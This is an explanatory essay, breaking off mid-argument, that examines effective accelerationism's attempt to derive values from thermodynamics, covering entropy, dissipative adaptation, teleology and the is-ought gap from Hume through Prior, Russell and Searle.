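# The is-ought gap and naturalistic fallacy objections to thermodynamic value claims

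## The argument from thermodynamics to acceleration

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that calls for faster technological growth, especially in artificial intelligence, and often appeals to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, to justify it. Its founders hold, roughly, that the laws of physics favor futures in which living and thinking things capture and use more energy, and that people should favor those futures too. The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and e/acc developed in open opposition to them. Accelerationism is a body of thought about the runaway growth of capitalism that originated mainly with the British philosopher Nick Land.

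The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who earned a doctorate in quantum machine learning, worked on quantum computing at Google and then started Extropic, which designs physics-based computing hardware for AI. He posted as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, until Forbes identified him in December 2023 (Fortune, 2023). His co-founder still used the pseudonym bayeslord. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon confirmed that they wrote the movement's manifesto together and said he hoped bayeslord would stay anonymous forever. They met in Twitter's live audio rooms and, by Verdon's account in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), bonded over a shared dislike of effective altruists and AI safety advocates. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), Verdon debates Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the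 cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, the first posts under the e/acc name appeared on 31 May and 1 June 2022. On 31 May, a user called swarthy published a newsletter of numbered theses that began with the goal of preserving "the light of consciousness" and went on to describe technology and markets as an unstoppable force. On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the programme a basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They describe the short post as a quickly assembled list of points from earlier conversations, but both supporters and critics of the movement treat it as a founding text. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) calls it the most interesting of the foundational writings. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*,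 a hostile essay, also treats it as the statement of e/acc's principles, and dismisses the talk of thermodynamics as a way to woo technologists who trust anything that sounds scientific. That may be a fair criticism of the style, but it leaves open whether the argument works, and judging that requires a little physics.

### Entropy, free energy and dissipation

A hot cup of coffee loses energy to the cooler air until both reach the same temperature, and it never warms up again by itself. Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* (2014) uses this example and explains that there are vastly more ways for the energy to be spread through the room than concentrated in the cup, so the random motion of the molecules leads, with overwhelming probability, to a spread-out arrangement. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's large-scale state. Physicists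 write it as S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, almost never falls.

Suppose the coffee is at 350 kelvin (77 °C), the room is at 293 kelvin (20 °C), and 1,000 joules of heat pass from the coffee to the room. A body's entropy changes by the heat it gains or loses divided by its temperature. The coffee therefore loses about 2.86 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains about 3.41, so the total rises by about 0.56.

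An ideal engine running between the cup and the room could have turned about 163 of those 1,000 joules into work, such as lifting a small weight. Those 163 joules were free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Without an engine, they became waste heat along with the rest. This conversion of free energy into waste heat is called dissipation. It produces entropy, and the lost work equals the room's temperature multiplied by the entropy produced. Every physical process dissipates some free energy, so the universe's capacity for useful work is always shrinking, as Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) explains, and in the long run the universe tends towards a uniform state in which nothing more can happen.

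Living things are not isolated systems, so they can stay orderly without breaking the second law. A plant takes in concentrated energy as sunlight, uses it to build sugars and gives off a more diffuse form of energy, infrared light. Its own entropy stays low, but the entropy of its surroundings rises enough that total entropy still increases. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued in 1944 that all life must work this way.

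None of this explains why plants should arise at all, so Verdon and bayeslord turned to dissipative adaptation, an idea from Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England proposed that when matter receives energy from an outside source and can shed heat into its surroundings, it can drift towards arrangements with a history of absorbing and dissipating that energy. Quanta Magazine reported that his colleagues generally accepted the formula behind the idea, but that his claim that it identifies the force behind life remained unproven.

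### The argument in steps

Philosophers distinguish descriptive claims, which are about how things are, were or will be, from normative claims, which are about what is good or what ought to be done. "The coffee will be cold in an hour" is descriptive, while "you ought to drink it now" is normative. Calling a claim descriptive does not imply that it is true.

Verdon and bayeslord did not write their post, the *Notes*, as a proof, and they list many of its points without saying which follow from which. Here is the argument with each claim placed after the ones it depends on.

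1. Matter with an outside source of energy rearranges itself so as to capture and dissipate more of that energy. The universe thus "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. (Descriptive.)
2. Life came out of this process. Living things replicate because more copies consume free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same principle. (Descriptive.)
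3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. It lets an organism find patterns in its environment that help it to acquire resources. (Descriptive.)
4. States, companies and other groups are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism tends to direct resources to the groups that are useful to civilization as a whole, and is for that reason "a form of intelligence". (Descriptive.)
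5. Thermodynamics therefore makes larger and smarter civilizations, which find and use ever more free energy, the more probable futures. (Descriptive.)
6. People should help this process along. One goal of e/acc is to "help its acceleration", and the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". (Normative.)
7. People should therefore leave markets and new technologies free to develop, resist control from above, and work to move intelligence onto non-biological hardware. (Normative.)

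Several words in the first five steps would normally express approval, but the authors qualify them. They gloss "favors" as a matter of the probability that something exists or occurs. When they call faster consumption of free energy "more optimal", they put the phrase in quotation marks and add that they mean it thermodynamically. Read this way, steps 1 to 5 contain a forecast and no recommendation. The authors also put "will of the universe" in quotation marks and gloss it as a "thermodynamic bias" towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations. The bias itself only repeats the forecast of step 5. But the authors also say that the movement aims to follow that will by "leaning into" the bias, and this aim goes beyond forecasting.

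It seems fair to read step 6 as a thermodynamic value claim: a claim that something is good, or ought to be done, because of what tends to happen according to thermodynamics. A defender could reply that step 6 is descriptive too, since "one goal of e/acc" is to speed the process up is strictly a report of what some people want. But the rest of the post does not fit that reading. It states that "we should seek" new sources of energy beyond the solar system, and it calls free markets the best way to deal with a new technology. Sympathetic readers also took the post to be saying what we ought to do. Turing Church, for example, agreed that "we should align with the will of the universe". Fridman told his listeners that the movement regards rapid technological progress as the ethically optimal course for humanity. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, Verdon described e/acc as a framework,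 built up from physics, for describing what is good and what is moral.

Step 7 has some support apart from the thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that a society with more variety in its companies, rules and technologies will adapt faster, and that regulators who suppress variety slow it down. They add that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, have poor information and, at the top of a hierarchy, are a single point at which corruption can enter. These are claims about how economies and governments behave, of a kind that economists argued over long before e/acc, and a person could accept all of them and think the thermodynamics irrelevant. The claims also don't specify what a society should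 adapt towards, and for that Jezos and bayeslord rely on the physics.

The post also uses this tendency to reassure people who fear advanced AI. It says that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at finding resources. It adds that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning highly capable minds with no conscious experience, because it would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. The post gives no evidence for this disadvantage, but the claim matters to its case. It declares no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate", meaning intelligence in living bodies, and predicts that intelligence will leave those bodies in order to spread to the stars. If the machines that spread it felt nothing, growth would no longer preserve consciousness, which the movement set out to do.

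### Three different targets

The *Notes* shift, sometimes within a sentence, between three accounts of what someone who accepts step 6 should increase.

One answer is entropy produced. The favoured futures in step 1 are those in which matter converts free energy "to more entropy", and step 2 treats faster conversion as the point of having more organisms. A second answer is free energy captured, which appears in the same sentence of step 1 and underlies the case for leaving the solar system, on the ground that most free energy lies outside it. The third is utility, which replaces entropy in the passage on the "will of the universe". The favoured civilizations there are good at extracting free energy and "converting it to utility at grander and grander scales".

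Producing entropy, capturing free energy, and benefiting people are different things, as the uses of natural gas show. If an oil company burns the gas off at the wellhead, it produces a lot of entropy and nobody benefits. If the company stores the gas in a tank, it has captured free energy and produces hardly any entropy while the gas stays there. If a hospital burns the gas to heat its wards, it may produce about as much entropy as burning it at the wellhead would, but it also keeps patients warm.

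Physicists can calculate entropy and free energy, but not utility, which the post never defines. At the start of the post, matter extracts "energy and utity" from its environment to preserve and replicate itself, so the word seems to mean usefulness for survival. The post later refers to "civilizational utility", and its account of capitalism uses "utility/energy", as if the two words were interchangeable. Economists use "utility" for how far people get what they prefer, and many moral philosophers use it for well-being. A reader who has either sense in mind will find the call to convert energy to utility much more attractive than a call to produce entropy, though only the second has any direct connection with the second law.

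This may just be loose drafting, because industrial societies have tended to raise all three together and the text's authors admit they wrote it quickly. But Verdon has not settled on one target since then. On Manifold he named the capture of free energy as the measure of progress and tied it to the Kardashev scale, which grades civilizations by how much energy they command. He also said he was trying to maximise how long civilization persists.

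There are four kinds of objection to the argument. The first concerns the physics in steps 1 to 5, specifically whether England's work supports such a general tendency and whether that tendency extends to companies and civilizations. The second concerns the move from step 5, a claim about which futures are probable, to step 6, a claim about what people ought to do. An advocate might try to close that gap by claiming that "good" just means some physical quantity, such as free energy captured, but this invites a third objection, about the meaning of the word. The fourth is practical. Whatever "good" means, a physical quantity is useful for choosing between futures only if it gives the better future the higher score.

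## What it means to say the universe favours something

The *Notes* explain "favors" in terms of probability, so step 1 should be checkable against what physicists know about which outcomes are probable. The relevant field is the thermodynamics of matter that an outside influence keeps away from equilibrium, such as a living cell or a pan of water on a stove. One of its central results compares a process with the same process run backwards.

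### Crooks's relation

Newton's laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. If two billiard balls collide on a frictionless table, a viewer can't tell whether a film of the collision is running forwards or backwards. Friction makes the direction obvious. In the forward film, a ball slows to a stop and slightly warms the cloth. In the reversed film, the molecules of the cloth all happen to push together on a resting ball and send it rolling, which Newton's laws allow but nobody will ever see.

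Gavin Crooks (1999), in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, gave the exact odds. He considered a finite system in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays the same however much heat they take in, while something outside the system does work on it. His example is a gas in a cylinder with heat-conducting walls, which a moving piston compresses. For any path that the system takes, described molecule by molecule:

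probability of the path ÷ probability of the reversed path = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the system releases into the bath, T is the bath's temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant. On the reversed path, every velocity is flipped and the outside work runs backwards, so the piston moves out exactly as it moved in. Since Q/T is the entropy the bath gains, the relation ties the entropy a process produces to how hard the process is to undo.

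A path that releases 10kT of heat, about half the energy a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP, is about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse. At everyday scales the ratio is far larger. In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an examination of e/acc's physics, the LessWrong forum writer dr_s uses a billiard table as an illustration. If a 170-gram ball rolling at two metres per second comes to rest on a table at 20 °C, the odds against the reverse are a number with about 36 billion billion digits. The relation is not in dispute. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026), a mathematical review, places it in a family of similar theorems that hold under different assumptions about how the molecules move.

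But Crooks's relation only compares a path with its own reverse, so it doesn't rank different destinations. Suppose a molecule can fold into shape B, releasing 10kT, or into shape C, releasing 20kT. It takes the path to B in one trial out of ten, but the path to C in only one out of a million, because reaching C means crossing a high energy barrier. The relation then fixes the probability of the reversed paths at about one in 220,000 for B and one in 485 trillion for C. Both are consistent with the physics, and B is 100,000 times as probable as C although C releases twice as much heat. More dissipation makes a change harder to undo, but it doesn't follow that the change is more likely to happen.

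### Comparing two end states

That further question is the subject of Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper that Jezos and bayeslord cite. A system starts in condition A, and an outside drive does work on it for a set time. Is it then more likely to be in condition B or condition C? Each condition is a large-scale one, such as "a seed" or "a plant", that many arrangements of molecules would fit. By averaging over the typical routes to each end state, the authors obtain an equation with four terms. In words, it comes to this:

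ln (probability of B ÷ probability of C) = Δ equilibration + Δ ease of return + Δ average dissipation − Δ fluctuation

Each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. If the total is positive, B is more probable than C, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in B's favour by about 2.7.

Equilibration is how closely the molecules match the pattern that the bath's temperature alone would produce, given the end state. Other things being equal, a more equilibrated state is more probable.

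Ease of return is the probability that the system goes back to A in the same length of time by the usual routes in reverse. A low barrier speeds up transitions in both directions, so this term largely reflects how easy the state is to reach. This is why a state can be more probable when it is easier to leave, which may otherwise seem odd.

Average dissipation is the work the system absorbs and wastes on its way to the end state, measured in units of kT. The phrase "dissipative adaptation" comes from this term, which is the only one of the four that resembles e/acc's claim.

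Fluctuation is how much the wasted work varies between routes, with most weight on the routes that waste unusually little. Other things being equal, greater fluctuation makes an end state less probable. Suppose B and C both dissipate 10kT on average, but the amount is spread evenly from 5 to 15kT for B and from 0 to 20kT for C. If the other terms are equal, B is about 74 times as probable as C because its dissipation varies less.

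England and his co-authors illustrate the equation with a particle in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on either side. A drive rhythmically lowers both the left-hand barrier and the energy of the left-hand state. The particle then tends to hop left, and only leftward hops release heat, so probability and dissipation are perfectly correlated. But this is because they designed the drive so that the particle can return to the middle equally easily from either side. They call the idea that driven systems always move in the direction of more dissipation "too simple to be true in general".

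Their other main example is closer to step 2 of the e/acc argument, which holds that living things replicate because more copies consume free energy faster. In the example, two types of particle copy themselves, one faster than the other. Among outcomes with roughly the same total population, the most probable by far are those in which the faster type dominates, and these have also produced the most entropy. But Perunov and colleagues point out that anyone could have predicted the winner from the growth rates alone, and that the example is meant to show that a thermodynamic description gives the same answer. The match between entropy and probability also depends on holding the total population roughly fixed. Past a certain size, larger populations are less probable than smaller ones, even though the extra copying produces more entropy.

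The dissipation in the equation is also only what the system dissipated on the way to its present state, and the system may have lost the ability to dissipate more. The paper's example is a wine glass that shatters when a singer hits the right note. The glass resonates with the sound and absorbs so much energy that it breaks, but the shards no longer resonate well. An outcome can thus be probable because reaching it dissipated a lot of energy, and still be worse at capturing energy than what came before. In other cases, such as self-replication, the capacity grows. Step 1 of the e/acc argument, that matter rearranges itself to capture and dissipate *more*, is a generalisation from only one of these possibilities.

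A system does not become more probable by using a lot of energy just to maintain itself. Once a driven system has settled into a steady state, average dissipation and fluctuation cancel out, so the heat it gives off as it cycles through the same states adds nothing to its probability.

Some physicists defend a stronger principle, that driven systems tend to produce entropy as fast as they can. This would suit e/acc better than England's equation does, but Perunov and colleagues carefully distinguish their own result from it. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) supports a version of the principle with a model of an electrical circuit that contains a self-organizing structure. The structure keeps evolving after its own entropy production peaks, and stops only when entropy production in the whole circuit, including the power source, reaches its maximum.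 The paper concludes that any such principle must specify which system's entropy it is about, and the claim that "the universe favours more entropy" does not specify this.

Other work points the opposite way. Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, showed that steady states in general produce neither the most entropy possible nor the least. In their simulations of large networks with many connections between states, though, entropy production tended to be close to the minimum. *Minimum-dissipation principle for synchronised stochastic oscillators far from equilibrium* (2024) describes a class of coupled oscillators that spend most of their time in the stable states that dissipate least. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, note that some models of molecular motors, the proteins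 that move cargo around a cell, become less efficient when driven harder. Rupe and Crutchfield (2023), in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, reviewed more than a century of attempts to find a general principle and concluded that no theory yet predicts what kinds of organization will emerge far from equilibrium.

None of this refutes England. His equation correctly summarises what follows from conservation of energy and the time symmetry of mechanics, and the hypothesis he draws from it may well hold for many systems. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) develops the hypothesis for a quantum system. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), however, calls the link between his equation and physical systems "still somewhat controversial". And a few good counterexamples are enough to refute a claim about how matter always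 behaves.

### A universe has no outside

Crooks's relation and England's equation both apply to a system in a heat bath with an outside source of work. dr_s gives three examples: a dish of bacteria that someone keeps warm and regularly shakes, a puddle of chemicals on the early Earth that lightning occasionally strikes, and the Earth itself, which absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space.

The universe as a whole does not qualify, since as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it to supply energy. The part we can observe does not qualify either, because nothing does work on it from outside, although its boundary might count as a very cold heat bath. That boundary is the cosmic event horizon, beyond which galaxies recede too fast ever to affect us again, and it should give off extremely faint radiation. That leaves only the ordinary second law, by which the universe uses up its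 free energy. The sentence in the *Notes* about what the universe "exponentially favors" therefore applies England's result to a system outside its scope.

An e/acc supporter can easily repair this by talking about the Earth, or any planet near a star. The repaired claim is at least of the right kind, but it cannot be derived from the equation. To calculate the ease of return, a physicist would need to know the rate of every transition the system can make, and Perunov and colleagues admit that someone who knew all this might as well simulate the system directly. For a planet, those transitions would include all of its chemistry and biology, and for a civilization, its politics too. dr_s finds no error in the derivation, but thinks anyone applying it to a planet would first have to do all the work the equation was supposed to save.

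The equation also shows what the word "favours" leaves out. A physicist can say that a given drive makes B more probable than C, starting from A, within a certain time. The claim in step 5, that thermodynamics makes larger and smarter civilizations more probable, specifies neither the alternative nor the period. Such civilizations may be more probable a century from now than stagnation or collapse. Historians and economists have evidence that bears on this, and it does not depend on the work of Crooks and England.

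### Tendencies and goals

Even if step 5 is true, and some physical process makes larger and smarter civilizations more probable, it doesn't follow that the process aims at them. A die with a hidden weight opposite the six lands on six more often than a fair die does, without aiming at six. The phrase "will of the universe" suggests teleology, which is explanation by goals or purposes. The proposal to follow this will is hard to carry out if the process has no goal.

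In an interview for Web of Stories, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr said that scientists and philosophers used the word "teleological" for five different things, two of which matter here. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches an end point only because of universal laws "like gravitation, or thermodynamics". For example, a dropped stone ends up on the floor, and a red-hot piece of iron brought into a room ends up at room temperature. He added that such processes have nothing to do with any cosmic teleology. He called a process "teleonomic" if it is goal-directed because of a programme. *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (Mayr, 1974) describes a programme as information, laid down in advance, that controls a process and leads it towards an end. The growth of an embryo and the migration of a bird are teleonomic because both depend on information that the organism carries.

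Pursuing a goal differs from merely tending toward an end state in how each responds to interference. A bird blown off course by a storm can correct its heading, but a hot iron wrapped in insulation cools more slowly and does nothing to make up for the delay. INTERS, an online encyclopedia of religion and science, draws a similar distinction. It counts the tendency of entropy to increase among mere end states, alongside coming to rest at the bottom, and reserves the word "goal" for outcomes that are useful or beneficial to something.

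On this test, the process in step 1 belongs with the stone and the iron. A defender might answer that England's matter does more than run down. Perunov and colleagues report that in their simulations a chemical mixture came to resonate with whatever frequency they drove it at, and that clumps of silver particles assembled under laser light have likewise "learned" to match it. But they put "learned" in quotation marks, and they describe a system that random motion shakes through many arrangements and that is more likely to get stuck in some than in others. No stored information guides it to a match, and the same mechanism sometimes destroys the match, as the wine glass shows. Their other candidates for this kind of adaptation include sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes, and few people would think a snowflake has a purpose.

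A better reply is that e/acc is mainly about living things, and biologists do say what hearts and wings are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last updated February 2026) reports that most people think such talk can't be eliminated from biology. Philosophers disagree over how to interpret it, but a popular account relies on natural selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. In the past, animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, which inherited the better hearts. Animals today therefore have hearts *because* hearts pump blood, not because they thump. On this account, pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. The "because" refers to a history of births and deaths, so the heart can have a function without anyone having designed it.

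This gives functions to organs, but no aim to the process that produced them. Natural selection preserves whatever led to more surviving offspring in the conditions of the time. In some lineages this meant larger brains, but fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes, and tapeworms, which absorb food through their skin, have no gut. Samir Okasha, in *Goal attributions in biology*, treats it as an open question whether even whole organisms literally have the goal of surviving and reproducing, or whether biologists only find it useful to talk as if they did. People and companies do have goals, and many of them want growth. But if the goals in the story belong to them, then "the will of the universe" refers only to what some of its inhabitants want.

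### Mill's dilemma

The advice to follow nature is much older than thermodynamics. The Stoics gave it, and so did many of the moralists the English philosopher John Stuart Mill criticised in his essay *Nature*, published posthumously in 1874. Mill argued that the word "nature" has two main senses and that the advice fails in both.

In one sense, nature is everything that happens or could happen, together with the laws that govern it. People can't help following nature in this sense, since they obey the laws of physics whether they build a dam or blow one up, so it is pointless to tell them to follow it. In the other sense, nature is what happens without deliberate human action. People can choose whether to imitate that, but Mill thought it irrational and immoral to do so as a rule. It is irrational because people act in order to change what would otherwise happen, as when they drain marshes,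 build breakwaters and put up lightning rods. It is immoral because natural events starve, freeze, burn and poison people every day, and anyone who took them as a model would be "the wickedest of men".

The same choice arises for the *Notes*. If the will of the universe is the laws of thermodynamics, then everyone already complies with it. A government that shuts down a data centre breaks no physical law. dr_s compares this to gravity, since someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey it. dr_s adds that if we have a choice about growth, nature's preference can't be all that strong.

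The comparison is a little unfair, because the claim is about a "bias", and people can resist a bias, just as they can resist the effects of gravity by using a parachute. So e/acc can avoid the charge of pointlessness by taking the will of the universe to be the usual or most probable course of events. But this is close to Mill's other sense, and the usual course of events is often not worth promoting. For most of history, a large share of children died before they grew up, and dr_s observes that nobody now treats this as a preference of nature's that we ought to respect. The great majority of species that have ever lived are extinct. If the probability of an outcome were a reason to promote it, we would have had reason to promote child deaths and extinctions too. An e/acc supporter will say that growth is different because it is good. That may be so, but then the reason to pursue growth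 is its goodness rather than its probability.

Mill thought that one version of the old advice to follow nature was sound. People should *study* nature to learn which of its properties will help or hinder their aims. This may be the most sensible way to read "leaning into" the thermodynamic bias, since it's easier to work with strong forces than against them. A sailor has good reason to learn the prevailing winds, but they don't determine which port she should head for, and she will sometimes have to sail against them to get there.

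### Nagel and Goff on cosmic purpose

The objection so far rests on the assumption that the universe has no purposes. Two contemporary philosophers have questioned it, though neither argues from scripture or believes in the God of traditional religion. Their work gives e/acc its best chance of taking "the will of the universe" seriously.

Thomas Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), argued that physics and evolutionary theory, as they stand, cannot explain why the universe contains consciousness, reason, and creatures who can recognize what is good. He suggested that there might be teleological laws in addition to the familiar ones. Where the ordinary laws of physics leave open what happens next, a teleological law would raise the probability of steps towards certain outcomes, such as life and minds. Unlike the bias of a loaded die, such a law would make a step more probable *because of* where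 it leads. No one would have to intend those outcomes, and Nagel, an atheist, hoped that no one did. He admitted that he was not confident that the idea made sense. In a review, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober rejected the demand behind it, arguing that science can explain how a remarkable thing came about without showing that it was likely to.

Philip Goff, in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), bases his case for cosmic purpose mostly on fine-tuning. Several of the constants of physics fall within the narrow ranges that allow complex matter, and so life. Goff thinks this is too unlikely to be chance, and that the constants have these values because they make possible a universe containing things of great worth. Many physicists prefer to suppose that there are vast numbers of universes with different constants, so that a few were bound to permit life. Goff replies that this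 is like walking into a casino, seeing one player on an astonishing run of luck, and concluding that the casino must be full. Other players would make it more likely that somebody wins, but not that this player does. He considers several possible sources of cosmic purpose, including laws like Nagel's and a designer of limited power, and is most drawn to the view that the universe itself is a conscious mind.

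If either Nagel or Goff is right, the universe could literally favour something. But this would be hard to combine with e/acc's argument. Jezos and bayeslord derive the tendency towards civilization from known physics, and England's equation uses only known physics, whereas Nagel proposes new laws because he thinks the known ones are not enough. A supporter of e/acc who appeals to Nagel can therefore no longer claim that thermodynamics has already settled the matter, and must rely on a hypothesis that nobody has found a way to test. Goff's evidence has a different limitation, because it concerns constants that were in place billions of years before there were any people and that permit a slow, cautious civilization as readily as a fast one.

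The purposes are also the wrong ones for a movement that wants to measure progress by energy. Nagel's universe tends towards beings for whom things can go well or badly, and Goff's towards whatever is valuable. Goff thinks the universe tends towards certain outcomes because they are good, and neither philosopher thinks an outcome is good because the universe tends towards it. We would have to know what is valuable before we could work out what the cosmic purpose requires of us, and we could not learn that by measuring how much free energy is captured. The part of e/acc that best fits either philosopher's view is the early goal of preserving "the light of consciousness", which is not derived from thermodynamics.

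Nagel himself gave a reason to doubt that a cosmic purpose would bind us in his earlier essay *The Absurd* (1971). If we learned that another species had bred human beings for food, we would know what we were for, but that would give us no reason to let ourselves be eaten. Mill made a related point about the natural world. He wrote that if anything in nature looks designed, it is the equipment with which so many animals torment and devour one another, and we don't conclude from this that we ought to do the same.

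Goff takes a middle position. He thinks people can live meaningful lives in a universe without purpose by doing things worth doing, but that a life could mean more if it also contributed to some good purpose larger than any of us. That seems reasonable, but it allows a cosmic purpose to matter only if the purpose is good, which the victims of the human-eaters would want to check. Even a good purpose might not call for haste. If the universe were somehow directed at the growth of conscious life, and there were a real chance that the machines now being built feel nothing, a person who wanted to serve that purpose might have strong reason to slow down and find out whether they feel anything.

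## Why a tendency does not yield a duty: the is-ought gap

Step 5 of the e/acc argument is that thermodynamics makes larger and smarter civilizations the more probable futures. Step 6 is that people should help the process along. Even if step 5 is true, the *Notes* give no premise linking it to step 6. Critics often object that you can't get an "ought" from an "is", a slogan that goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. The slogan is not quite true as it stands, but philosophers have since worked out which part of it is, and their results show what e/acc would have to add.

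### Hume's observation

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume described a pattern in every system of morality he had read. The author begins by proving that God exists, or by making observations about human affairs, and connects his statements with "is" and "is not". Then, without announcement, every statement contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume called this change imperceptible but of the greatest importance. He argued that an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so the author must explain how he deduced it from statements of an entirely different kind.

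Hume wrote only that such a deduction "seems altogether inconceivable", and some scholars, including Alasdair MacIntyre, read the passage as a demand for an explanation rather than a denial that there could be one. But many philosophers have drawn from it the thesis that no normative conclusion follows logically from purely descriptive premises, which is known as the is-ought gap or Hume's Law. The idea behind it, as Pigden puts it in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, is that in logic you cannot get out what you haven't put in.

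The is-ought thesis is only that values do not follow from facts by logic alone. Even "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" without the meaning of "bachelor". Pigden points out that Hume himself used a definition to move from facts to values. Hume defined virtue as whatever quality of mind gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, then looked to experience to find out which qualities do so, so he can't have thought that facts and values were unconnected. Whether "good" has a meaning that could help e/acc in the same way is a separate question.

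### Prior and the New Zealanders

Arthur Prior, a New Zealand logician, defended Hume's thesis as a young man and then, in 1960, published a set of arguments that seem to refute it. The best known goes like this:

- Many English people drink tea.
- Therefore, either many English people drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because an "either/or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. The premise is descriptive. If the conclusion is normative, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". Someone might insist that the conclusion isn't really normative, since the half that makes it true is about tea. Prior then has a second argument:

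- Few English people drink tea.
- Either many English people drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Now both premises count as descriptive, and the conclusion is clearly normative. However we classify the "either/or" statement, one of the two arguments crosses the is-ought gap.

In 1989 the philosopher Charles Pigden explained what is fishy about this. The first argument remains valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" or "ought *not* to be shot". The "ought" is vacuous, in that any other expression of the same grammatical type would do as well. An e/acc supporter could use Prior's trick to infer, from the premise that civilizations tend to grow, that either civilizations tend to grow or we ought to build more data centres. It would follow just as validly that either civilizations tend to grow or we ought to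 demolish the data centres we have. In Prior's second argument the "ought" is not vacuous, but it already appears in a premise. Pigden proved that, in ordinary logic, an "ought" can appear non-vacuously in a conclusion only if it appears in the premises.

Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", but many logicians give it special rules, much as they do for "not" and "all". Pigden therefore has to deny that their systems are genuine logic. His repair also makes the "either/or" statement moral in one argument but not in the other. Brown rejects this in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, arguing that if a sentence is either moral or not, whatever argument it appears in, then Prior did refute at least one reading of Hume's law.

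### Changing the standards and keeping the facts

Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, avoids both problems by classifying sentences by what makes them true instead of by which words they contain. She starts, as logicians of "ought" usually do, with a set of possible worlds, some of which count as "superb". "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb world. A sentence is normative if changing which worlds count as superb, while keeping all the facts the same, can turn it from true to false. Otherwise it is descriptive.

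Her theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion whichever worlds count as superb. To prove this, suppose the premises are true and some change in which worlds count as superb would make the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. This gives a case with true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

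Prior's first argument falls under the "unless" clause because the popularity of tea makes its conclusion true under any standards. In his second argument, a change of standards can make the premises false, so the premises taken together are not descriptive.

The theorem rules out very little, and one could object that its "unless" clause lets in every counterexample by definition. It is useful because it describes the exceptions. Any normative conclusion that follows from the facts holds under every standard, so it can't help anyone choose between standards. Suppose civilization will either grow as fast as it can or hold back, and the probability of fast growth is 90 percent. We ought to grow if only the fast future counts as superb, and to hold back if only the restrained one does. The probability is the same in both cases, and raising it to 99.9 percent would not change either conclusion.

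Things are different if one of the futures is impossible. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", and it seems to follow that nobody has a duty to do what nobody can do. This inference draws a conclusion about duties from a premise about what is possible. In many logics of "ought", whatever is necessary is also obligatory, and for this reason Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, called the unrestricted form of Hume's law false. Both inferences fall under Russell's "unless" clause, since an impossible world can't be a superb one.

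Verdon told Fridman that he doesn't think stagnation or slowing down "is actually an option". If he meant that the laws of physics rule them out, it would follow that nobody has a duty to slow down. But that conclusion would make no practical difference, since nobody could slow down anyway. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proved that, even with principles like "ought implies can" added to the logic, descriptive premises show that something ought to happen only if they also show that it does happen, in which case a movement like e/acc isn't needed to bring it about. The *Notes* claim only a bias, which leaves a slower future possible, so the is-ought gap remains.

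### Searle's promise

In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle attempted something more ambitious than Prior had. Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, set out to obtain a particular duty for a particular man. Slightly reworded, the steps are these:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. In saying so, Jones promises to pay Smith.
3. By promising, Jones takes on an obligation to pay.
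4. Jones is therefore under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones therefore ought to pay.

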